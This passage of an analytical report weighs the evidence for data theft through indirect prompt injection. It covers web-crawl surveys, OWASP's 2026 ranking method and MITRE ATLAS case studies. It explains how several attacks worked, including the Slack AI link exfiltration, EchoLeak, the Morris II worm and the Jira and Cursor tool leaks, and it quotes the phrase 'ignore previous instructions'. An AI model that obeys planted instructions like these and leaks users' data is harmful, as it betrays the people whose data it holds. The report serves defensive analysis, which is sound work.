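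An attacker who doesn't care whose data they steal has an easier time. If someone sent one email to each of 10,000 firms, and the average chance of success was 0.5%, the expected number of victims would be 50. That expected total would be the same even if the successes weren't independent, for example if they all came from firms with the same badly configured assistant.

### Instructions planted on the web

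None of these tests can show how often anyone sends such an email. Researchers can't access private mailboxes, so most have searched public web pages instead.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), working with Giancarlo Pellegrino, describe the most detailed search in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses. They searched it for 3,963 phrases common in prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected devices and servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

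Most of the instructions had nothing to do with theft. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers in this table overlap:

| Purpose | Instructions found | Typical request to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI's work | 8,894 | Return a list of random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
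| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Stealing information | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Nine of the 13 attempts at theft targeted the system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. Many of the remaining instructions came from website owners who wanted to keep AI programs away from their work, so not all 15,387 instructions were attacks.

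Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them, in 5,200 trials. The smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials measured whether models followed the instructions while summarising, and no real user lost data in them.

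Google also searched Common Crawl. It looked for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place, and had people check the results. It found a few attempts to steal data, all fairly crude, and its example was a website author's experiment. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. It found 32% more malicious instructions in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 archive, but it did not give the number of cases, so the increase could be from a very small base.

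AI News (2026) reported this study with the claim that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google had found instructions that might hijack an agent if it obeyed them, but did not report that any agent had. The same caution applies to Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten instructions planted on live websites. At least one sought API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services, but this shows only an attempt to steal them.

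A more serious problem with searching for known phrases is that it finds careless attackers most easily. A search for "ignore previous instructions" or "if you are an AI" would have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. Google may be right that attackers are unsophisticated, but its method would have produced much the same result if skilled attackers were avoiding the usual phrases.

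Common Crawl also leaves out private email, pages behind a login and most social media. Many of the best demonstrations of data theft started with an email or a shared document. Someone planning to steal data from Ruth's firm would have little reason to put the instructions on a public website.

### Unit 42's malicious websites

A March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead draws on telemetry, the records that the company's security systems collect about web pages. It describes 12 cases and identifies 22 techniques for building an injection. Some hide the text, for example by giving it a font size of zero or the same colour as the background. Others disguise the wording by encoding it or splitting a sentence across several parts of a page. The most common way to deliver an instruction, at 37.8%, was to leave it in plain view.

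The case that attracted the most attention dates from December 2025. A page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to tell an AI system that the advertisement had passed its checks, evidently to get a scam past an automated advertising review. Unit 42 calls it the first reported real-world attack of this kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which one worked against a review system in use. A successful attack would have got a fraudulent advertisement published, but would not have stolen any data.

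This is still better evidence of criminal intent than a prank on a personal website, because whoever built the page was trying to make money and put real effort into the injection. It also weakens the claim that only researchers are interested in prompt injection.

Only one of the 12 cases concerned the theft of sensitive information. It was a visible notice at the bottom of a personal website, apparently meant to make a company's AI reveal contact details. Unit 42 rated it "critical", the highest of its four levels. Unit 42 grades attacks by what the attacker wants because, it says, defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. The ratings are useful for deciding what to block, but they don't measure harm. A line telling an AI to delete its database is also rated critical, even if no AI with a database ever reads it.

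### Counting "promptware"

Researchers have also tried to learn about attacks by reviewing published cases. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has grown into a form of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. getting the instructions into the model's input;
2. overcoming the model's safety training;
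3. finding out what data and tools are available;
4. remaining in the system after the first conversation;
5. receiving new commands from the attacker;
6. spreading to other users or programs;
7. doing the intended harm, such as stealing data.

An attack can skip stages. Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024, went through five. It arrived by email, used role-play to get past the model's restrictions, and stayed in the mailbox that the victim's assistant searched. It then made the assistant copy its instructions into outgoing messages, which infected other people's assistants. It could also steal data.

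Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. They give three figures for the number of cases that reached four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the table of results. The individual entries add up to 22. Counting only cases from 2025 and 2026 gives 15, so the introduction may have left out the seven from 2024.

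The paper describes a steady increase in cases that reached four stages, from none in 2023 to seven in 2024 and 15 in 2025–2026. The total number of cases in the review also rose, from three to 12 to 21. The share that reached four stages went from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, a modest change in such a small sample. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and researchers who want attention have a good reason to demonstrate more elaborate attacks than those of the year before. The trend is therefore poor evidence about what criminals are doing, though it is good evidence that products with memory and more tools allow longer attacks.

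The paper calls its cases "incidents" and "studies" but counts them together. Data theft is the most common final stage, but researchers carried out the thefts as demonstrations, including those from Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Notion AI. The clearest financial loss is the $47,000 that someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over in November 2024. That money was the prize in a public game in which players paid for the chance to talk Freysa into giving it up.

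### Thefts that nobody notices

The web studies and the promptware review contain no confirmed case of a criminal using indirect prompt injection to steal a real victim's data. This is some reassurance, because if such thefts were very common, a few would probably have been discovered when attackers were careless or offered the stolen data for sale.

A lack of reported data thefts is less reassuring than a lack of reported burglaries, because the victim still has the data and may not notice anything wrong. Ruth would get her summary as usual. If the stolen text left through a familiar service, as in the EchoLeak and Superhuman attacks, a company's network staff would see nothing odd in their logs. Dziemian and colleagues point out that most users look only at an agent's final answer, and the full record of its actions is usually too long for a person to check. CAISI's ransom task also required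 the agent to delete the email it had used to send out the files.

If a criminal later used the bank details, Ruth's clients would notice the missing money, but they might never connect it to an email she had not opened. An investigator could blame a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and the theft would then be counted under the wrong cause in the statistics.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This is the one hint that companies have traced some breaches to prompt injection, since an average implies actual cases. The figure doesn't show how many cases there were, or whether the instructions came from outside content or from someone typing directly into a chatbot.

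The test results can't fill the gap either. An 81% success rate doesn't measure how many criminals are trying, and it applies only to the tasks CAISI chose and the agent it built. Ruth's risk could be far lower if her assistant cannot send mail without her approval, or higher if it has a tool that AgentDojo does not simulate.

Once the maker of an AI application knows how an attack such as EchoLeak sends data out, it can search its own servers' logs for earlier requests of the same form. If makers published which logs they had searched and how far back those logs went, outsiders could judge how far to trust an assurance like Microsoft's about EchoLeak.

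## OWASP: combining expert votes with incident counts

Nobody can yet measure how often criminals steal data through prompt injection, but companies with limited budgets still have to decide which risks to address first. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks to help them decide. OWASP based the first two editions on which risks practitioners thought mattered most. For the third, in August 2026, it also counted recorded incidents, and the results differed sharply from the practitioners' views on the top-ranked risk.

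### Three editions

The first edition came out in 2023. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software-security firm ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time and that the contributors had only a general sense of how language models worked. They thought prompt injection was comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers can mostly avoid. Wilson now considers prompt injection inevitable.

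The second edition is called the 2025 list, although its cover is dated 18 November 2024. Prompt injection stayed first, and sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth to second. The ranking, like the first edition's, was based on practitioners' judgement. That is a reasonable way to rank new risks, because people who defend systems know about attacks that never become public. But they also follow the news, and a dramatic demonstration may worry them more than a mundane fault that causes more trouble.

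Eric (2026), a Taiwanese blogger who checked the official document in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found the third edition on OWASP's resources page on 5 August. The project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, and it had not changed a week later. Anyone who relied on the main page that week would have copied the outdated ranking.

The table uses the order Eric took from the official document. The 2025 positions come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, which sells security testing.

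| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes how the model behaves |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Personal data, trade secrets or passwords that leak through the model's output or training data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Models, software packages and datasets from unreliable sources |
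| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training or reference data |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Unlimited use of computing power, which can run up bills or interrupt the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Believable errors that people or programs act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | The developer's hidden instructions, tool descriptions and other background |
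| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Faults in the searchable stores from which an application retrieves text |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it |

Even careful accounts of the changes contain errors. Invicti says excessive agency rose the most on the list, but it rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four. ReversingLabs says the scope of embedding weaknesses expanded, but the quotation it prints underneath shows that the expansion was in improper output handling.

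A risk's rank can change without OWASP having learned anything new about it. The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 points out in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) that the entry on excessive agency gained little new content when it jumped to third. The company interprets the jump as a sign that a long-expected danger had started to appear in practice. OWASP added to the entry on improper output handling but moved it down to last place. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, says this was because everything above it had become more urgent.

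### What OWASP counted

OWASP's team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The team then built programs called classifiers to sort the text of these records into categories. According to ReversingLabs, 6,639 of the records contained enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or about 14%, did not count towards the ranking.

Only some of the records are "real-world AI security incidents", as OWASP's press release calls them (OWASP, 2026), because vulnerability databases also include flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as the one in GitLab. Patel told ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm, which is a fair description of the harm database but not of the vulnerability databases. Invicti mentions only the vulnerability databases, yet calls the whole collection "real" incidents.

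The mix of databases also affects which risks look common. Databases of harms tend to include news stories about chatbots that invented facts, so misinformation should rank high there. Bugs that let a stranger crash or overload a server have had CVE numbers for decades, which may have raised the count for unbounded consumption. A prompt injection flaw in a hosted assistant is less likely to appear in either type of database, because it often gets no CVE number and a researcher's demonstration harms nobody. If OWASP had taken more of its records from one type and fewer from the other, the ranking could have been different even if the actual risks were the same.

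Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti reports how often the classifiers agreed with human readers, or whether one record could count towards several risks. Both matter for the ranking. Suppose that 100 of the 6,639 records concerned a certain risk, and the classifier found them all but also wrongly assigned 2% of the other records to it. That would add about 131 false cases and more than double the total. Even a 2% error rate could therefore move a rare risk up several places.

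A public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, shows what a more open count might look like. It has more than 7,000 entries, each with a date, a severity rating, labels from both of OWASP's AI lists and a field for a CVE number. Readers can filter the table and look at individual entries. The index is similar in size to OWASP's set of 7,714 records, but that may be a coincidence, and there is no established connection between the two. If OWASP released its records in this form, outsiders could check a sample of the labels in an afternoon.

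### Combining the vote with the count

OWASP gave the practitioners' vote about three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted the data to be able to move an entry "by a tier", but no further, where the vote and the data differed widely.

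The practitioners put prompt injection first. On incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it would not have made the top ten. (OWASP must therefore have considered at least eleven risks.) The obvious way to combine the two is to average the ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank in the incident data

If prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth in the data, its weighted average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Eleventh place in the data, the best that OWASP's statement allows, would still give 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree. If that means it was second in both, its average is 2, and it should be at the top of the list. Prompt injection would have needed to come fourth or higher in the incident data to beat it.

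So either OWASP did not simply average the ranks, or "fully agree" means something looser than having the same rank in both the vote and the data. The second is plausible, because Invicti also writes that the vote and the data agree "most clearly" on excessive agency, which is hard to reconcile with full agreement on a different entry.

Averaging scores would give a different result. Ranks throw away the margins. If nearly every practitioner named prompt injection as a top concern and far fewer named the runner-up, the ranks would still be only one apart. With scores, prompt injection stays first as long as

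0.75 × (its lead in the vote) > 0.25 × (its deficit in the incident data)

which means that its lead in the vote only has to be more than a third of its deficit in the data. Suppose 15% of the records concerned sensitive information disclosure and 3% concerned prompt injection, a deficit of 12 percentage points. A lead of just over 4 points in the share of votes would then be enough. But if OWASP had first stretched both sets of scores to run from 0 to 100, the deficit could be close to 100 points, and prompt injection would need a lead of about 33. Both methods give the vote "75%", and they could easily produce different winners.

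It's also possible that OWASP used the data to prompt discussion and settled some positions by judgement. The remark about tiers suggests this, although a rule that a wide gap moves an entry by a tier should have moved prompt injection down. According to Invicti, prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count. If that is right, the arithmetic alone did not keep it there.

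ReversingLabs and Invicti both report the weights, but neither gives a formula, the vote totals or the number of records for each risk, so readers cannot recalculate the list from their accounts. Prompt injection could have ranked first because it won a large majority of the vote and the rule was applied mechanically, or because the project's leaders decided to set the data aside in this case.

The data seems to have had more effect on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data. Invicti says this was the widest gap on the list. If misinformation was ninth in the vote and first in the data, its weighted average rank would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, and it did finish seventh. This match proves little, since an entry's final place also depends on the averages of the others. But the calculation does show that the incident data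 has limited influence, because with a quarter of the weight, a difference of ten places in the data changes the average by only 2.5.

### The "defense effect"

OWASP argues that few prompt injections are recorded because defenders work so hard to stop them, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP calls this the "defense effect". On this view, the count understates the danger, and a company that stopped paying for defenses because the count was low would soon see more attacks succeed.

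The argument is sound within limits. Few people die of measles in countries where most children are vaccinated, but the vaccine is still needed there. AI companies spend money on defences against prompt injection, and some of those defences work. For example, Anthropic's safeguards made repeated attacks on one of its models succeed less often, though not by enough to stop a persistent attacker.

It is harder to explain why defence would push only this risk out of the top ten and leave its neighbours near the top. Companies have also spent decades protecting confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in the records. This may be partly because the entry includes accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's typical case is a user who enters private data that the model later reveals to someone else, which a defence against attackers would not prevent. Excessive agency is more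 of a problem for OWASP's argument. The measures that contain a hijacked agent, such as fewer tools and narrower permissions, should also reduce the number of excessive agency incidents recorded, yet by Invicti's account the incident data supported that risk's rise to third.

OWASP's own experts are not very confident in the defences either. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June, two months before the list appeared. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, successful attacks should be getting more common, and more of them should be reaching the databases. The useful defences could plausibly be outside the model, in software that limits the damage. In that case, many injections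 would still succeed but achieve nothing.

The other weakness of the defense effect is that it can explain almost any incident count. OWASP takes the low count as a sign that defenders are fighting prompt injection, but it could also have taken a high count as evidence that prompt injection was dangerous. To test the idea, OWASP would need figures that a public database doesn't hold, such as how many attempts companies blocked, or whether weakly defended applications suffer many more thefts than similar, well-defended ones. If blocked attempts rose while successful attacks fell, that would be good evidence for OWASP's explanation.

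The count may also be low because many flaws in hosted products, including those in Notion AI and Rovo, never get a public record. Some prompt injections must be missing for this reason, but flaws that belong under excessive agency would be missing too, because they occur in the same products. The missing records can therefore explain why the total is too low more easily than why prompt injection is so far behind the other categories.

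The way the classifiers sorted the records could explain that. Prompt injection is how an attack starts, and a record usually concentrates on what happened afterwards. For example, there might be 100 records of attacks in which a planted instruction made an assistant send out private files. If the classifier files each record under its result, sensitive information disclosure gets 100 and prompt injection gets none. If it files them under the cause, the numbers are reversed. If it allows two labels, both risks get 100. Prompt injection could therefore rank first or last based on the same records.

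OWASP's diagram of the ten risks shows how likely such confusion is. Eric describes it as a set of rings, with ways into the system on the outside, the final harms in the centre, and four risks between them that make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, embedding weaknesses and improper output handling. An attack travels inwards, so a single theft can pass through three or four entries on the list, and any method that counts it under only one entry leaves out the others. Intrinsec had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it classified two injection attacks by Varonis under excessive permissions in its survey.

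Criminals may also use prompt injection less than researchers do, and searches of the public web support this a little. Or criminals may use it without anyone noticing, which no count of public records can rule out.

Of these explanations, filing by result seems the most likely to have had a large effect, because it lowers the count for prompt injection and raises it for the entries with high counts. OWASP could check this with its existing records by sampling a few hundred from sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency and counting how many began with a planted instruction. If a large share did, the practitioners were right to put prompt injection first, but the defense effect would be a poor explanation for that ranking.

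### Where data theft appears on the list

The Top 10 has no separate entry for data theft. If a hidden paragraph in a stranger's email makes Ruth's assistant search her archive and forward her clients' bank details, the theft falls under three entries. The hidden paragraph is prompt injection, the assistant's unrestricted power to send mail is excessive agency, and the loss of the bank details is sensitive information disclosure. The 2025 edition included a nearly identical attack scenario under excessive agency. It suggested three defenses, any of which would have stopped the theft: a mail tool that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

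Two of the lower entries concern how an attacker prepares. Hidden context exposure now includes descriptions of the tools an application can use, as well as the developer's instructions. Invicti reports that OWASP treats such leaks mainly as a way to make other attacks worse, and that their severity ranges from informative to critical when a leak can lead to large-scale data theft. In Zenity's attack on the Copilot Studio agent, for example, the researchers first asked the agent what tools and data it had. Embedding weaknesses include planting false or hostile text in the store that an application searches. The EchoLeak email did something close to this by repeating its instructions under headings that employees were likely to ask about.

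Improper output handling covers the last step. In 2026 OWASP expanded this entry to include programs that automatically load outside content mentioned in a model's answer, and Invicti notes that the entry lists them as an exfiltration channel. Rehberger demonstrated this kind of leak against ChatGPT in 2023, using images. The 2025 edition had already described such a theft, but as an example of prompt injection. The new wording gives responsibility to whoever builds the part that displays the answer, which is better because a developer can stop images from loading even if the model can still be fooled.

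Unfortunately, this advice is now under number ten, although blocking outbound routes is often the cheapest protection against data theft. A team that started at the top of the list and ran out of money halfway would spend a lot on prompt injection, which it cannot fully prevent, and might never reach the image loader. Some related advice is in an even less likely entry, unbounded consumption, which is mostly about excessive use and cost. Infosecurity Magazine lists limits on the model's network access there, and these also make it harder to send stolen data out.

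In practice the order may matter less than it seems. Eric reviewed the recommended measures for all ten risks and found that six rest on the same few principles: give the model as little access as possible, check permissions in ordinary software, and treat the model's output as untrusted wherever it ends up. If Ruth made her assistant's mailbox read-only, she would be following the advice under several entries. Eric also concludes from the diagram of rings that a company should first decide which harm would be worst for it and then work outwards. For an accountancy firm that is probably the loss of clients' data, whatever its position on the list.

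The project leaders generally advise people to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. According to ReversingLabs, they believe they now have evidence to support this advice. The incident data supports part of it by showing that failures happen, but it cannot show that containment works, because that would require comparing systems with and without it.

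Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, accepts the advice in principle but fears that companies will respond with more approval screens and filters. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves differently on every run, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would rather have systems that detect a failure quickly, find its cause and adapt. That may work when an agent breaks a program, because someone can restore the old version, but it is much less useful against data theft, because adapting doesn't recover stolen data. By the time Ruth's system had detected the email to the stranger, the stranger would have the bank details.

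### The disclosures behind the text

Researchers' demonstrations influence the list's wording more visibly than its order. The 2025 entry on excessive agency listed PromptArmor's article on Slack AI as a reference. This report counts that as inclusion because OWASP itself cited the finding, whereas it counts PromptArmor's use of OWASP categories to label one of its own supplier reports as only a mapping.

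The 2026 entry on prompt injection describes attacks that begin with text planted in trusted places that strangers can write to, such as a support ticket, a feedback form or a list of reported bugs. The text makes the user's assistant act with the user's own permissions, for example to copy out private code. The passage, as quoted by NTTデータ先端技術, cites 2025 work by the security firm Invariant Labs. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed while working there that a message in a public GitHub project could make an agent reveal the contents of private projects, and their attack closely fits the description. The citation shows that OWASP's contributors found such work instructive, but it doesn't show how often criminals use such attacks.

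### Exploit round-ups and the list for agents

Between editions, OWASP publishes round-ups of recent exploits. According to the news site Claw Times, the one for the first quarter of 2026 describes eight incidents and labels each with categories from both the 2025 list and a newer list for agents. The site calls it a "comprehensive AI exploit taxonomy", though eight cases are too few to justify that description. Readers can scrutinize a round-up more easily than a count of thousands, because they can see which cases OWASP chose and dispute the labels.

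One of the eight was a real attack on Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and January 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude to look for weaknesses and write code to exploit them. The attack exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP's labels for it include excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure.

Those labels are odd, because the attackers used an AI model as a tool to break into other people's computers rather than tricking an AI application into giving up its users' data. The labels have some basis, since private data did get out and an AI did do harmful things, but a developer who wants to know how often applications leak data should leave this case out. If the classifiers for the 2026 ranking treated similar cases the same way, the figure for sensitive information disclosure would include break-ins in which no AI application leaked data.

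The newer list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first appeared in December 2025. According to Invicti, the older list applies when a model is a component in an application, and the newer one applies when the model acts on its own, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. Ruth's assistant would fall under the older list if it only summarised emails she pasted into it. Once it can search her archive and send messages, she needs both lists.

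The agentic list starts with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes the agent's objective, and EchoLeak is one of the examples given. Tool misuse is second. A theft through an agent's email tool could therefore be classed as prompt injection and excessive agency on the LLM list, and as goal hijack and tool misuse on the agentic list. Having two lists allows more precise advice to developers, but it also adds two more categories under which the same attack can be counted.

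### Contributors and sponsors

OWASP credits hundreds of AI security experts with the 2026 edition. In its press release, it also announces that the project has passed 30,000 members, but explains further down that these are members on LinkedIn. That figure is a measure of interest, and readers can't tell from it how many people voted, who they were or whom they worked for.

Many of the known contributors work for companies that sell security products. Wilson and Rock Lambros led this edition of the project, according to Cyber Security News. Wilson is also the chief AI and product officer of Exabeam, a security company. Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers reported on malicious websites, describes itself in the press release as a contributor to the list.

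Companies also pay to sponsor the wider project. In September 2026, OWASP announced F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as new silver sponsors. The announcement also included statements from PromptArmor and Zenity under a heading for sponsors and supporters. Trend Micro describes itself as a gold sponsor in *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*

These companies stand to gain from the ranking. Michael Bargury, a founder of Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, says in his statement that the vote and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency, and that this "tells enterprises where to start". But companies have also given their AI applications many more tools since 2024, which is an obvious innocent explanation for the rise of excessive agency. There is no sign that a sponsor bought a position on the list, and any one sponsor would find it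 hard to control hundreds of voters from competing firms.

A bias that all the voters share would be harder to notice. People who work on attacks are likely to rate them above mistakes, and the vote did place prompt injection first and misinformation near the bottom. The incident data was a sensible correction, because the counts in a database don't depend on what its users sell. But OWASP gave the data a quarter of the weight and then explained away its most awkward result.

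PromptArmor shows how closely the parts of this system are connected. OWASP cited PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI, and the firm uses OWASP's categories to organise the reports it sells and publicly supports the project. None of this is improper, and the list would contain much less about how data theft works if it were written without such firms.

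## MITRE ATLAS: turning demonstrations into numbered techniques

The theft from Ruth's mailbox falls under three risks on OWASP's list. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, can cover it in a single record, because MITRE divides each attack into steps and labels each one.

MITRE publishes the catalogue as a website and as a data file that anyone can download. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has four main kinds of entry:

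- A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration. There are 16.
- A technique is a way of achieving it, with a number such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection. Some techniques have sub-techniques, such as AML.T0051.001 for the indirect kind.
- A mitigation is a defence. The newest, AML.M0036, limits the computing resources that one request can use, and cites OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption.
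- A case study describes one attack as a series of steps, each with a technique and a tactic. MITRE labels it an "exercise" if it was a demonstration and an "incident" if it was a real attack, though it does not always keep to this.

The same technique can serve different tactics. When planted text made Anthropic's computer-using agent delete a user's files, MITRE classed the agent's use of a tool as Execution. When a stranger's support ticket made an agent read other customers' tickets, MITRE classed the same technique as Privilege Escalation, because the stranger had gained the agent's wider access.

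Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if it has appeared in a real attack. For example, MITRE gives the "feasible" rating to reading a victim's journal articles to plan an attack, and the "realized" rating to collecting the public models and datasets that a victim uses.

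The levels help a security team with little time, but they don't measure how common a technique is. A technique used against fifty products would still be rated "demonstrated" if only researchers had used it, and a single use by a criminal would change the rating to "realized".

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and Cunningham and Dotter write that new submission procedures have made this easier. Their announcement gives no rule for which proposals MITRE accepts.

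### The attack on Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions about a company's Slack messages. It searches the private channels the user belongs to and all the company's public channels, including those the user has never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could use public channels to steal data from private ones.

In the demonstration, a developer had saved an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker used an ordinary account in the same workspace to create a public channel and post one message there. Nobody else joined the channel, and other users would see it only if they searched for it. The message contained words that matched a question about the key, followed by an instruction to put the key into the address of a link. The link's text was an instruction to log in again.

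When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the private message and the attacker's. It then answered with an error message and the link. If the developer clicked the link, the key went to the attacker's server. The attacker never had access to the private channel and did not need to know what was in it.

The developer would have had trouble finding out what happened. Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, where the planted message produced an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations depended partly on chance.

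PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack asked questions over the next two days and replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, and that letting every member search public channels was "intended behavior". Slack's reply did not address the key in the private channel, though it may have been fair as a comment on the first video. The open search of public channels also let the attacker's message into the developer's answer. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, wrote that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

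PromptArmor went public on 20 August, only six days after its first report. It said this was because Slack AI had just started reading uploaded files, which might let an attacker without a Slack account hide instructions in a PDF. PromptArmor had finished its tests before that change and had not tried this attack, but thought it very likely to work. It advised administrators to stop Slack AI from reading files.

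This advice was sensible, but it would not have stopped the attack PromptArmor had demonstrated, which used an ordinary message. For a short time, attackers could read in the article about a working method that administrators could not block with the recommended setting. But Slack had just rejected the report, and it released a patch before the end of the month. Slack might have taken much longer if PromptArmor had waited to publish.

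### The attack as eight steps

MITRE recorded the attack as case study AML.CS0035:

| Step | What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | The researcher wrote words that would match a question about the key | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Resource Development |
| S01 | The researcher wrote the instruction to put the key in a link | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Resource Development |
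| S02 | The researcher created an ordinary account in the workspace | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Initial Access |
| S03 | The researcher reached Slack AI by posting in public channels | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | AI Model Access |
| S04 | Slack AI added the planted message to its searchable store | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Persistence |
| S05 | The victim asked for the key, and Slack AI followed the instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Execution |
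| S06 | Slack AI retrieved the key from the private channel | RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Credential Access |
| S07 | Slack AI displayed the link, and the victim clicked it | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Exfiltration |

A company could intervene at several steps in the table, such as by restricting who gets an account (S02), keeping channels with only one member out of the search (S04), or removing outside links from the answers (S07). The table also shows that the attack was limited to someone with an account in the victim's workspace, whereas the EchoLeak attacker needed only an employee's email address.

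The label for S06 depends on what the attacker stole. MITRE used Credential Access because an API key is a credential. PromptArmor says the same method would work on any private message. If the developer had asked about salaries, MITRE would probably have used a technique for collecting data from an AI service, although the flaw and the repair would have been the same. Someone searching ATLAS for threats to personnel files could easily miss the Slack case because it is listed under attacks on credentials.

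MITRE's case study also does not mention the missing citation, Slack's reply or the patch, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the attack still works. Other case studies include the maker's response. The Slack case study's only reference is PromptArmor's article as first published in its newsletter.

### Three techniques for getting data out

Three techniques cover most of the ways in which data leaves a language-model application:

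| Technique | How the data leaves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | The user's program displays an answer containing an image or link with the data in its address | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack AI |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | One of the agent's tools sends or publishes the data | Copilot Studio, Jira, Cursor |
| LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | The model writes the data into its ordinary output, which reaches the attacker | Morris II |

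Response rendering covers both images that load automatically and links that the victim has to click. Grouping them makes sense for developers, because the fix for both is to control what the application displays. The grouping is less useful for judging danger. The Bard attack stole users' conversations without a click, while a suspicious Slack user could have ignored the link.

Tool invocation is broader. In the Jira case, researchers from the network-security firm Cato Networks filed a support ticket containing planted instructions on a company's public help page. When a support engineer asked Claude to help with the ticket, the instructions made Claude collect details from other customers' tickets and post them in a reply that the researchers could read. In the Cursor case, the firm Backslash hid instructions in the title of a web page. After asking the user for permission, Cursor ran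 a command that sent files of login details to the researchers' server.

The third technique overlaps with the second. The Morris II worm made an email assistant include private data in a reply. If Ruth's assistant did this and sent the reply automatically, the result would be the same as if the stranger had told it to use its email tool. MITRE recorded Morris II in March 2025, before AML.T0086 existed, which may explain why it chose the third technique.

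MITRE doesn't use these labels for every theft. In the 2023 attack on Bing Chat, planted text made the chatbot ask for the user's name and offer a link with the name in its URL. The Slack attack took data out the same way, but MITRE classed the Bing Chat method as a form of phishing under Initial Access. None of the case study's five steps comes under Exfiltration, so a search for AML.T0077 would miss it.

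### What the case studies count

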